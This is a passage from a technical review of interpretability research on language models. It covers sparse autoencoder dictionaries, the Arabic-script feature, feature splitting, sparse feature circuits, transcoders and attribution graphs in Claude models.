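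Now suppose that the dictionary has the right three directions, and that A and B are both active, so x = (0.5, 0.87). If the encoder uses the feature directions as its weights, with b and c at zero, it finds the right two features at half strength, as before: f = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The decoder gives

x̂ = 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.25, 0.43)

The remaining error is (0.25, 0.43), and its squared length is 0.25, a quarter of the squared length of x.

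An encoder can improve on this by using weights that differ from the decoder's. If its weights are two-thirds as large and each entry of b is ⅓, it still recovers each feature exactly when that feature occurs alone, and it recovers A and B together at strength ⅔, which cuts the squared error to 0.11. However, it also gives all three elements a strength of ⅓ when no feature is present. The reconstruction is still correct because their directions cancel, but these strengths add a penalty of λ to the loss. The penalty also biases the strengths downwards. With A and B both at strength s, the loss is (1 − s)² + 2λs, which is lowest at s = 1 − λ rather than at the true value of 1. Later designs, such as the gated, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders that *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites, change parts of this method.

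More powerful algorithms exist for finding the strengths, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding the exact sparsest combination. Bricken and colleagues also worried that a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access. Their encoder is a matrix followed by a ReLU, much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the network at separating features.

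### A layer of 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues tested dictionary learning on what they considered the simplest language model that nobody understood. It is a transformer with one layer, 128 numbers per token in its residual stream and 512 MLP neurons with a plain ReLU. They trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, and trained a second copy from different random starting weights for comparison.

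The researchers recorded the neurons' activations at 250 tokens in each of 40 million passages, and trained each autoencoder on about 8 billion of these vectors. The dictionaries ranged from 512 elements, one per neuron, to 131,072, but most of the published tests use a dictionary of 4,096. Of those 4,096 elements, 168 were never active in 100 million tokens and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. The researchers excluded both groups from their later analyses, leaving 3,636 elements.

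In a one-layer model, the MLP's contribution goes almost directly to the output, so a learned feature's effect is nearly proportional to its strength. This makes effects easy to measure. It also makes directions more likely to be a good description, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their results might not carry over to deeper models.

### One learned feature: Arabic script

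Feature 3450 in the dictionary is active on text in Arabic script, which is used to write Farsi and Urdu as well as Arabic. Arabic letters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, so a program can estimate how likely a token is to be in Arabic script without using the model. Bricken and colleagues used this estimate to check their description of the feature.

The researchers first checked specificity, meaning how often Arabic script is present when the feature is active. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. The proportion rises with the feature's strength, from 25 per cent when it is barely active to 98 per cent at strengths above 5. The curve neurons were also much less specific when weakly active. But when the researchers weighted each token by the feature's strength, most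 of the total came from Arabic script, and weak activity has little effect on the output in this model.

Sensitivity, meaning how often feature 3450 is active when Arabic script is present, is lower. The feature is not active on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but another learned feature is active in exactly those places. The model also splits many Arabic letters into two tokens. Feature 3450 is active only on the second, and a third feature is active on the first. The correlation between the strength of feature 3450 and the program's estimate was 0.74 over 40 million tokens. This correlation reflects both specificity and sensitivity. "Arabic script" is a good description of when the feature is active, but the dictionary divides the script among several features.

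The researchers multiplied the feature's direction by the weights that lead from the MLP layer to the output, which approximates how much the feature raises or lowers the model's score for each possible next token. Most tokens have values close to zero, but a small separate group, mostly pieces of Arabic letters, has clearly positive values. The researchers then ablated the feature by replacing x with x − fᵢdᵢ, which removes its contribution and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. In the example they discuss, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, and its prediction of a full stop, which other scripts also use, got better.

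They also steered the model by giving it the numbers from 1 to 10, which have an obvious continuation, and fixing the feature at the highest strength they had observed. They report that in experiments of this kind, the generated text matched the feature's description. The autoencoder had learned only from the activations, with no information about how the model used them, so the agreement between what activates the feature and how it changes the output is independent evidence that the model computes with this direction.

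A search through the neurons would not have revealed the Arabic script feature. Bricken and colleagues looked at the 20 texts that most strongly activate each of the 512 neurons. Only one neuron's set included any Arabic script, in a single text, and 18 of the other 19 texts were in English. The feature's direction has entries with an absolute value of at least 0.1 for 27 neurons. The three largest are negative, so the feature depends partly on certain neurons being less active. The neuron whose activation correlates best with the feature, neuron 489, responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Describing it as a neuron for foreign text would not explain how the model tells Arabic from Russian or Korean.

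The researchers ran similar tests on three other features, for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters.

| Learned feature | Correlation with the program's estimate | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model | What the best-correlated neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 | Neuron 489: a mixture of non-English languages |
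| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 | Neuron 489 again |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 | Neuron 67: mostly other text, with very little DNA |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 | Neuron 470: base64, code, HTML labels, parts of web addresses |

The figure for base64 is low at least partly because the program also counts strings of hexadecimal digits, for which the dictionary has a separate feature. The same neuron is the best match for both Arabic and Hebrew, although the dictionary has a different feature for each. Bricken and colleagues chose all four features because a program can recognise their contexts, and they admit that most features would be harder to test this way.

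### Typical features and typical neurons

To find out how interpretable the typical feature is, co-author Adam Jermyn rated a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation, not just the strongest, and rated 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons. He gave each range up to 14 points, based on his confidence in a description, how well it fit the active tokens and the tokens that the unit makes more likely, and how specific it was.

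The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the single rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. The rater had helped write the scale, on which narrow descriptions earn more points, but specificity is worth at most 3 points, far less than the 12-point gap between the medians. A greater limitation is that one person's failure to find a description for a neuron doesn't show that none exists.

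Automated tests covered more units. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote a description of each unit from 49 examples and then, in a separate session, used the description to predict the unit's activation in 60 new ones. The predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. In another test, Claude used the same descriptions to judge whether a unit would make a given token more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

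A control experiment showed that a feature's description can accurately predict its activation while reflecting only the text, not anything the network has learned. The researchers shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in the trained model, which destroys whatever it has learned, and trained a dictionary on the result. On the activation test, the shuffled model's median feature scored higher than the real model's. Many of the shuffled model's features respond to one particular token wherever it occurs, which makes them trivial to describe, but they scored no better than chance on the output test. The effects of learned features are therefore better evidence that they tell us about the network.

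Bricken and colleagues also measured how much of the layer's work the dictionary preserves. They replaced the layer's activations with the rebuilt ones and compared the increase in the model's prediction loss with the increase from setting all the activations to zero:

share recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with rebuilt activations) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

The dictionary of 4,096 elements recovered 79 per cent, and the largest dictionary recovered 94.5 per cent. These figures probably make the dictionaries look better than they are. Setting a whole layer to zero is a harsh baseline, and in informal experiments the researchers reached similar percentages by training a transformer with a small MLP layer. The missing part may also consist of many rare features, in which case each further percentage point would require more of them than the last. The measure also counts the contribution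 of every element in the dictionary, including those that nobody can describe.

### The same features in a second model

Bricken and colleagues compared the dictionaries of their two models, which had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. If dictionary learning merely imposed a convenient description on one network, one might expect the two dictionaries to differ. For each feature in the first dictionary, the researchers looked for the feature in the second whose strengths correlated best with its own over the same text. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the models' neurons in the same way.

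The features' effects on the output are harder to compare. The activation strengths of the two Arabic-script features have a correlation of 0.91, but their effects on the scores of all possible next tokens have a correlation of only 0.23. Both features raise the scores of Arabic tokens, but they differ in many small effects on other tokens, which the researchers attribute to interference between overlapping directions. In an extreme case, two features' strengths have a correlation of 0.98, but their effects are negatively correlated. Both are active on an abbreviation for a scientific journal and strongly promote the full stop that follows it, and their other effects look like noise. When the researchers counted only effects on the tokens that actually came next, features with similar strengths mostly had similar effects too.

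This is good evidence that the learned features are reproducible, but comparing two networks with identical designs and data is an easy test. Bricken and colleagues also point to features that resemble earlier findings in other models, and some of those findings were neurons. For example, they had already found a base64 neuron in a model with a different activation function, designed to give neurons clearer meanings. The same property can appear as a single neuron in one model and only as a direction in another.

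Like the Arabic-script feature, most learned features in one replication involved many neurons. Bricken and colleagues published this replication by Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, who trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model. A single neuron accounted well for 4 per cent of his learned features, and a group of two to ten neurons did so for another 4 per cent. The remaining 92 per cent were spread over many neurons.

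### Larger dictionaries split features

Researchers choose the number of elements in a dictionary, and the features change with it. The dictionary with 512 elements has a single feature for base64, the one with 4,096 has three, and one with 16,384 has many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

Each of the three base64 features has its own role, although they seemed redundant at first. One is active mainly on letters and another on single digits. The model's vocabulary joins adjacent digits into one token, so another digit can't follow a single-digit token, and the second feature gives digits low scores as the next token. The third is active on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a pattern the researchers found only after decoding its strongest examples. They hadn't thought to look for this distinction in a model with 512 neurons.

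Features for common words also split. One of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred features that mainly respond to "the" in different contexts. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical writing promotes words like "denominator" and "theorem". A larger dictionary has a separate feature for "the" in machine learning texts, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier". Features can also merge from one dictionary to the next, so the pattern is not a simple tree.

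Features that split from the same parent tend to point in similar directions. This changed how Bricken and colleagues understood superposition. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features spread out to avoid interfering with one another, but in the real layer they form clusters. Bricken's team suspects this is mainly because features with similar effects on the output need similar patterns of neurons. A small dictionary would then cover each cluster with one broad feature, and a large one would split it into narrower ones. If so, choosing the wrong size is not disastrous, because a small dictionary still gives a usable summary.

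The sparsity penalty could also cause splitting by itself. Suppose the triangle's dictionary gains a fourth element at (0.5, 0.87). It can then rebuild A and B together with one element at strength 1, for a penalty of λ, instead of two elements for 2λ. The example still has only three features, and the fourth element represents two of them together. Bricken and colleagues accept that their penalty may cause too much splitting, but they also think some combinations are useful to the model. If the model represented "the" and physics separately, it could only add their effects, while a feature for "the" in physics can promote exactly the nouns that follow "the" in physics texts. Splitting alone therefore does not show which features belong to the network.

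### From small models to Claude 3 Sonnet

Another group had independently published similar results a month earlier. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, mainly studied the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They used automated descriptions to compare learned features with the stream's own coordinates, random directions and directions found by two standard statistical methods. The learned features scored clearly higher in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth and almost disappeared in the last layer.

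The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons in the strict sense, so this comparison is weaker evidence about neurons than it might seem. In the MLP layers, which do contain neurons, Cunningham and colleagues found many features that were easier to describe than the neurons, but so many others were never active that the dictionary sometimes had fewer active features than the layer had neurons.

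They tested cause and effect with sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which should continue with "Bob". They replaced Bob with another name, ran the model on the changed sentence, and recorded the strengths of the learned features. They then copied some of those strengths into the run on the original sentence. They needed to replace fewer learned features than principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, to bring the model's predictions close to those for the changed sentence.

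However, the reconstructed activations were a poor substitute for the originals. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream in one layer of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so the reconstruction had lost a good deal of the information the model used.

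The method had not yet been shown to work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million elements on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 elements were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the elements were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use.

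Many of the features are far more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest observed strength, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another feature is active on many kinds of errors in code but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Increasing its strength made the model report an error in correct code. When the researchers gave the model code with an error and set the feature to a strongly negative value, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the error.

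Templeton and colleagues also checked whether individual neurons matched these features. For 82 per cent of the features they sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer correlated with the feature above 0.3. In automated tests on 100 random features and 100 random neurons, the features were significantly easier to describe than the neurons. The neurons they inspected by hand typically responded to several unrelated contexts.

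Features split here too, with one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary becoming two in the next and eleven in the largest. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but even in the largest dictionary the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how common it was. They estimated that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with around a billion working elements. The model might still represent a concept that lacks its own feature through a combination of broader features.

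### What a list of active features leaves unexplained

A feature can be strongly active without having much influence on the answer. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which is correctly completed by "Sacramento". The five features whose removal had the largest effect were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which look like steps in the reasoning. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the sentence, so dozens of features were more active but had less effect. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it illustrates why one has to measure the effects of features as well as list them.

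A more basic objection is that even a complete list, with all the effects, would describe what a layer produces without explaining how its neurons compute it. In the one-layer model, the strength of the Arabic-script feature is

f = ReLU(e·(h − c) + b), where each entry of h is hⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ·r + aⱼ)

Here r is the layer's input from the residual stream, wⱼ and aⱼ are the weights and constant of neuron j, and e is the feature's row in the encoder. The weights wⱼ are part of the network, but e belongs to the autoencoder, and each neuron applies a ReLU before the encoder reads its activation. To explain why the feature is active on Arabic text, we would have to follow the input through every neuron that matters to it. For a curve detector, by contrast, Olah and colleagues could point to the line detectors that excite it and the connecting weights. The dictionary does not explain the neurons either.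 It gives neuron 489's activation as a constant plus a sum over all the active features, each multiplied by its entry for that neuron, and this sum may have many unrelated terms.

One answer is that the neurons are an implementation detail. The rest of the model receives only the layer's total contribution to the residual stream, so anyone who understands that contribution knows everything about the layer that can affect the output. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to learn what the layer contributed on a given input, but it doesn't explain how the layer produced that contribution. It also raises a problem with training the dictionary on neuron activations. The one-layer model projects its 512 activations down to 128 numbers, so many differences between activation vectors never reach the output. The reconstruction loss penalises errors in those differences as much as any others,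 so the dictionary may use some of its elements to represent activity that has no effect on the output.

Researchers can partly make up for the missing mechanism by tracing features from layer to layer. Cunningham and colleagues took a feature that predicts closing parentheses, removed features from the previous layer one at a time, and measured how much the parenthesis feature's activation fell. Repeating this for earlier layers gave a tree of the features that influence it. The tree shows that one feature influences another on the sampled texts, but not how the neurons in between compute that effect. Transcoders, which learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input, replace that computation with sparse units whose connections researchers can read.

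## Circuits built from learned features

Researchers can build circuits from the features in a learned dictionary, using units that people can describe to explain how parts of a model affect one another. *Zoom In* had allowed a circuit's nodes to be directions as well as neurons, so this was an obvious step once researchers could find good directions. Some researchers keep the model unchanged and measure how its learned features affect each other and the output. Others replace the model's MLP layers with a sparse network whose weights a person can read, and study that network instead.

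### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, worked on an intact model. They chose Pythia-70M, which Cunningham and colleagues had also studied, and trained separate sparse autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of each layer. The reconstructions missed between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance, so putting them in place of the real activations would have changed the model. Marks and colleagues therefore kept the missing part as a separate term:

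x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c + ε

Everything before ε is the autoencoder's reconstruction, and ε is the part of x that the reconstruction misses on that input. The sum equals x exactly, so researchers can rewrite the model's computation in terms of features and errors without changing its output. Each strength and each ε can then be a node in the circuit. Researchers can measure an error node's effect, but they can't describe what the node represents.

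To find the nodes that matter, the researchers estimated each one's indirect effect. This is how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" after "The teacher" changes when the node is given the value it would have on "The teachers". They used attribution, multiplying the change in the node's value by the gradient averaged over ten evenly spaced steps from the singular value to the plural one. Suppose the preference depends on a feature through ReLU(f − 1), and f is 0 on the singular input and 4 on the plural one. The true effect is 3, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the simplest estimate, which uses only that gradient, is also zero. Over the ten steps (0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 4), the gradient is 1 at eight of them, so the averaged estimate is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. In Pythia-70M, the simplest estimate was accurate for most nodes but too low in the earliest layers.

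The researchers kept every node whose average effect exceeded a threshold. They then estimated each connection's effect and kept the connections above a second threshold. Higher thresholds give smaller circuits that explain less.

The main test was subject-verb agreement in four kinds of sentence. Nearby words help least in sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete" rather than "managers". To measure faithfulness, the researchers set everything outside the circuit to its average value and tested the circuit on sentences they had not used to find it. Fewer than 100 feature nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to recover half. When the researchers instead ablated the circuit and kept the rest, removing a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, but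 the same effect required removing hundreds of neurons.

These numbers are weaker evidence against neurons than they appear. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of the vectors that their autoencoders take as input, including the residual stream, and not for the hidden units of an MLP layer. Features need not align with these coordinates, so a circuit made of the coordinates should be large. Arora and colleagues later found that circuits of MLP hidden units can be about as small as feature circuits.

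The error nodes also helped the feature circuits. Marks and colleagues point out that counting an error node as one node is unfair, because it is a whole vector rather than a single coordinate, and they repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for the attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best faithfulness any circuit could reach. The researchers also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because units in earlier layers respond to particular words that may not occur in the test sentences.

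To get a circuit small enough to label by hand, the researchers raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained for the sentences about athletes and managers. These nodes form two pathways. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb forms. In the other, features that detect the boundaries of the clause "that the managers like" help carry the information about "athlete" to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb. This is a sensible algorithm, and the model uses much of the same circuit for phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". But the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21, so most of the behaviour depends on nodes that the researchers left out.

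### Removing features from a classifier

A description of a circuit is more convincing if someone can use it to change the model in a way they intended. Marks and colleagues tried this with a classifier that had wrongly learned to rely heavily on gender. They trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

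The researchers found a circuit of 67 features that explained the classifier's output. They looked at the texts that activate each feature and the tokens it promotes, judged 55 features irrelevant to the person's profession, and set those to zero. They used no labelled data that separated profession from gender. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, a gender accuracy near 50 per cent means the output contains almost no information about gender, and the worst group is whichever of the four the classifier gets wrong most often.

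| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Without the 55 features people chose | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then trained further on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Without the 55 features that contribute most to gender | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Without the 55 neurons that contribute most to gender | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
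| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

After further training, the edited classifier was nearly as good as one trained on balanced data. The researchers had planned to have people choose neurons in the same way, but they could interpret almost none of them. Instead, they used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons with the largest effect on gender accuracy. The neurons still gave a worse result than the features, despite this advantage, which the hand-picked features did not have. But 55 neurons may carry a much smaller share of the gender signal than 55 features do, and these neurons were again only coordinates. The experiment shows that the feature descriptions were good enough to act on, but it is weaker evidence that hidden units could not have served the same purpose.

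Researchers have since built feature circuits for image models too. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, trained autoencoders on the residual streams of three vision transformers. In the second layer of one, they found curve detectors that together cover all orientations, much like InceptionV1's curve family. In the same model, feature circuits averaged 94 per cent faithfulness across a range of sizes, compared with 61 per cent for neuron circuits.

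Some of the gap between features and neurons depends on how researchers estimate effects. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy. Before Kim and colleagues corrected for this noise, their neuron circuits scored 26 per cent, about the same as randomly chosen neurons. The correction more than doubled that score and raised the score of feature circuits from 74 to 94 per cent. But in another of the three models, it barely improved the neuron circuits. A neuron circuit may therefore be large because the method of choosing neurons was poor, as well as because neurons are a poor choice of unit.

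### Transcoders

Like the tree of features that Cunningham and colleagues traced, a sparse feature circuit measures effects without showing how the neurons in between produce them. A transcoder gets around this by doing the layer's job with sparse units:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

ŷ = Df + c

Here x is the MLP layer's input, and ŷ approximates y, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. The formulas look like an autoencoder's, but training minimises a sparsity penalty plus the distance from ŷ to y, rather than to x.

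Transcoder features read from the residual stream and write to it, so the direct connection between two of them is a single weight. If feature s has the output direction dₛ and a later feature t has the input weights eₜ, that weight is eₜ·dₛ. If the weight is 0.5 and s is active with a strength of 3, s adds 1.5 to the sum that determines whether t is active. One can read this weight much like the weight between a line detector and a curve detector. But the transcoder's units now do the computation instead of the network's, so it matters more whether learned features belong to the network or to the method.

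At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

a⁽ⁱ⁾ = JumpReLU(E⁽ⁱ⁾x⁽ⁱ⁾)

ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾ = D(1→i)a⁽¹⁾ + D(2→i)a⁽²⁾ + … + D(i→i)a⁽ⁱ⁾

The vector a⁽ⁱ⁾ lists the strengths of the features that read at layer i, and the matrix D(k→i) holds the directions that the features of layer k write into layer i. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The sparsity penalty also differs from that of Bricken and colleagues. It scales each feature's strength by the size of its output directions and passes the result through tanh, which levels off at 1. The penalty therefore barely grows when an already strong feature becomes stronger, so it biases strong features downwards less.

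Letting features write to later layers makes the circuits shorter. In many models, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and each block rescales the stream before reading it, so information fades unless later layers repeat it. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for the country that matches Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately on each layer gave a path with seven steps of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced these with features in the first layer.

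The shorter path may also be less accurate. In the graph with separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. If it also happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder reaches the same answer by a different mechanism.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

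Replacing the output of every MLP layer with the transcoder's version, while leaving the attention layers unchanged, gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues built replacement models for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in about 50 per cent of test cases. The researchers tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so this figure leaves out the easiest predictions.

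Errors in one layer change the next layer's input and accumulate. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream, then hold both fixed in the local model. They also add the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's reconstruction as a constant. On that prompt, the local model's output then matches the original's exactly. This match is not evidence that the mechanism is right, because the added constants would produce it however bad the transcoder was.

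With these quantities fixed, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. The sum that feature t receives before its threshold is

hₜ = a₁w₁ₜ + a₂w₂ₜ + …

where a₁ is the strength of an earlier node and w₁ₜ is its total weight to t over all direct routes, through the residual stream and through the fixed attention. Each term is an edge in the attribution graph. The nodes are the active features at each token, the input tokens, the errors and the most likely outputs. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher who traces a path back to one can go no further.

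Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total entering the same node, so that each node's inputs become shares that add up to 1. The influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them, where each path counts as the product of its shares. If A is the matrix of shares, the influences are

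B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the output "Austin" receives 6 units from a Texas feature and 2 directly from a Dallas feature, and the Texas feature receives 3 units from Dallas and 1 from an error node. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25 in both cases. Dallas then has an influence of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.81 on the output, and the error node has 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19. (The numbers are invented.)

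The researchers rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80 per cent of it, then prune the edges in a similar way. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. For one prompt about an acronym, 55 nodes remained. The researchers then group features with similar roles into what they call supernodes, such as one for all the features that respond to "Digital" in different contexts. They do this by hand, so the final diagram depends partly on their judgement.

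### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

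In the graph, features for Dallas excite features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" excite a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas group and the capitals group together excite features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also have direct positive connections to the Austin features, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

This graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original model. They inhibited each group of features by setting the features to a negative multiple of their usual strength. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but had little effect on the capitals group, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the capitals group made the model answer with something other than a capital.

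They also ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph with features for California and Sacramento. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced the capital of California. The experiment goes further than Templeton and colleagues' ablations on a question about Kobe Bryant, which showed that features for California and capitals mattered but not how they were connected.

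The intervention was forceful, however. Ameisen and colleagues note that they often have to set features to negative values, or to strengths well above normal, before the output changes. They suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism. Some of the predicted effects are also inevitable. When the attention patterns are held fixed, features are directly connected by fixed weights, so changing one feature must change those it connects to. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the effects on the model's final output as the most important confirmation.

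### How reliable the graphs are

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more systematically by ablating every feature in them for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, so the graphs are a useful guide to what to test. The researchers also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). But the differences grew considerably over the following layers, so long chains of steps are less trustworthy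 than short ones.

Researchers can check descriptions of individual features more strictly in arithmetic, because they can run the model on every problem. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the last digit along one path and estimates the size of the sum along others. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 while keeping the tens digit. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 in the same way would give 92.

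One intermediate feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The researchers had mislabelled it as a feature for sums ending in 5, based on examples of ordinary text. They made several mistakes of this kind, and they expect labels to be even less precise in areas where nobody can check every case. The model needs intermediate features because a unit that reads two numbers separately adds their contributions before applying its threshold. Its total for 1 + 4 plus its total for 2 + 3 must therefore equal its total for 1 + 3 plus its total for 2 + 4. If it is active on both of the sums that make 5, it must also be active on at least one of the others, so no single feature or neuron can detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers.

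### A mechanism researchers already knew

Researchers can also test the method on behaviour whose mechanism is already known. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found MLP neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small and built an attribution graph for this sentence. The transcoder's token accuracy was 59 per cent, which Goodfire considered consistent with Anthropic's results.

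They used the graph to find several features that promote large numbers, without the laborious experiments of the original study. But these features adjusted to the starting year much less consistently than Hanna and colleagues' neurons did. One of the most influential promotes years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would support 62 even after 1790. Another has an effect only when the starting year is between 6 and 14, and a third only when it is exactly 11. The transcoder had divided part of what looked like a general rule into special cases.

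Another feature promotes even years after odd ones. In ordinary text, it is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons", so it may represent opposition in general. Nobody had reported anything like it in the neurons, and it is unclear what the feature contributes to choosing a later year.

The procedure may explain some of the mismatch. Goodfire selected features from a single prompt with the year 1711, which favours features specific to 11, while Hanna and colleagues had combined results from many prompts. For some features, the texts that activated them most strongly suggested a different role than their measured effect on the output did. The replication confirms that transcoders find relevant features, but on this task the neurons gave a cleaner account.

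### What the graphs leave out

Because the method fixes the attention patterns, it can trace what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph attributes the answer to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that attention picked out that word because it had followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

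Error nodes can hide just as much. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This limits the graphs' use for checking a model's safety, since unusual inputs are often the ones that matter.

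The graphs also show only active features, although an answer may depend on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer a question. To find the suppressed features, the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Feature splitting also makes it hard to tell when two graphs show the same mechanism. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

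A graph covers one prompt, whereas the weights between InceptionV1's neurons apply to every image. Transcoder features also have weights that hold across prompts, but many of these weights only reflect interference between features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues filtered them out by giving more importance to pairs of features that are often active together. This made many connections easier to interpret, but it tends to discard real inhibition, because two features are never active together if one reliably suppresses the other.

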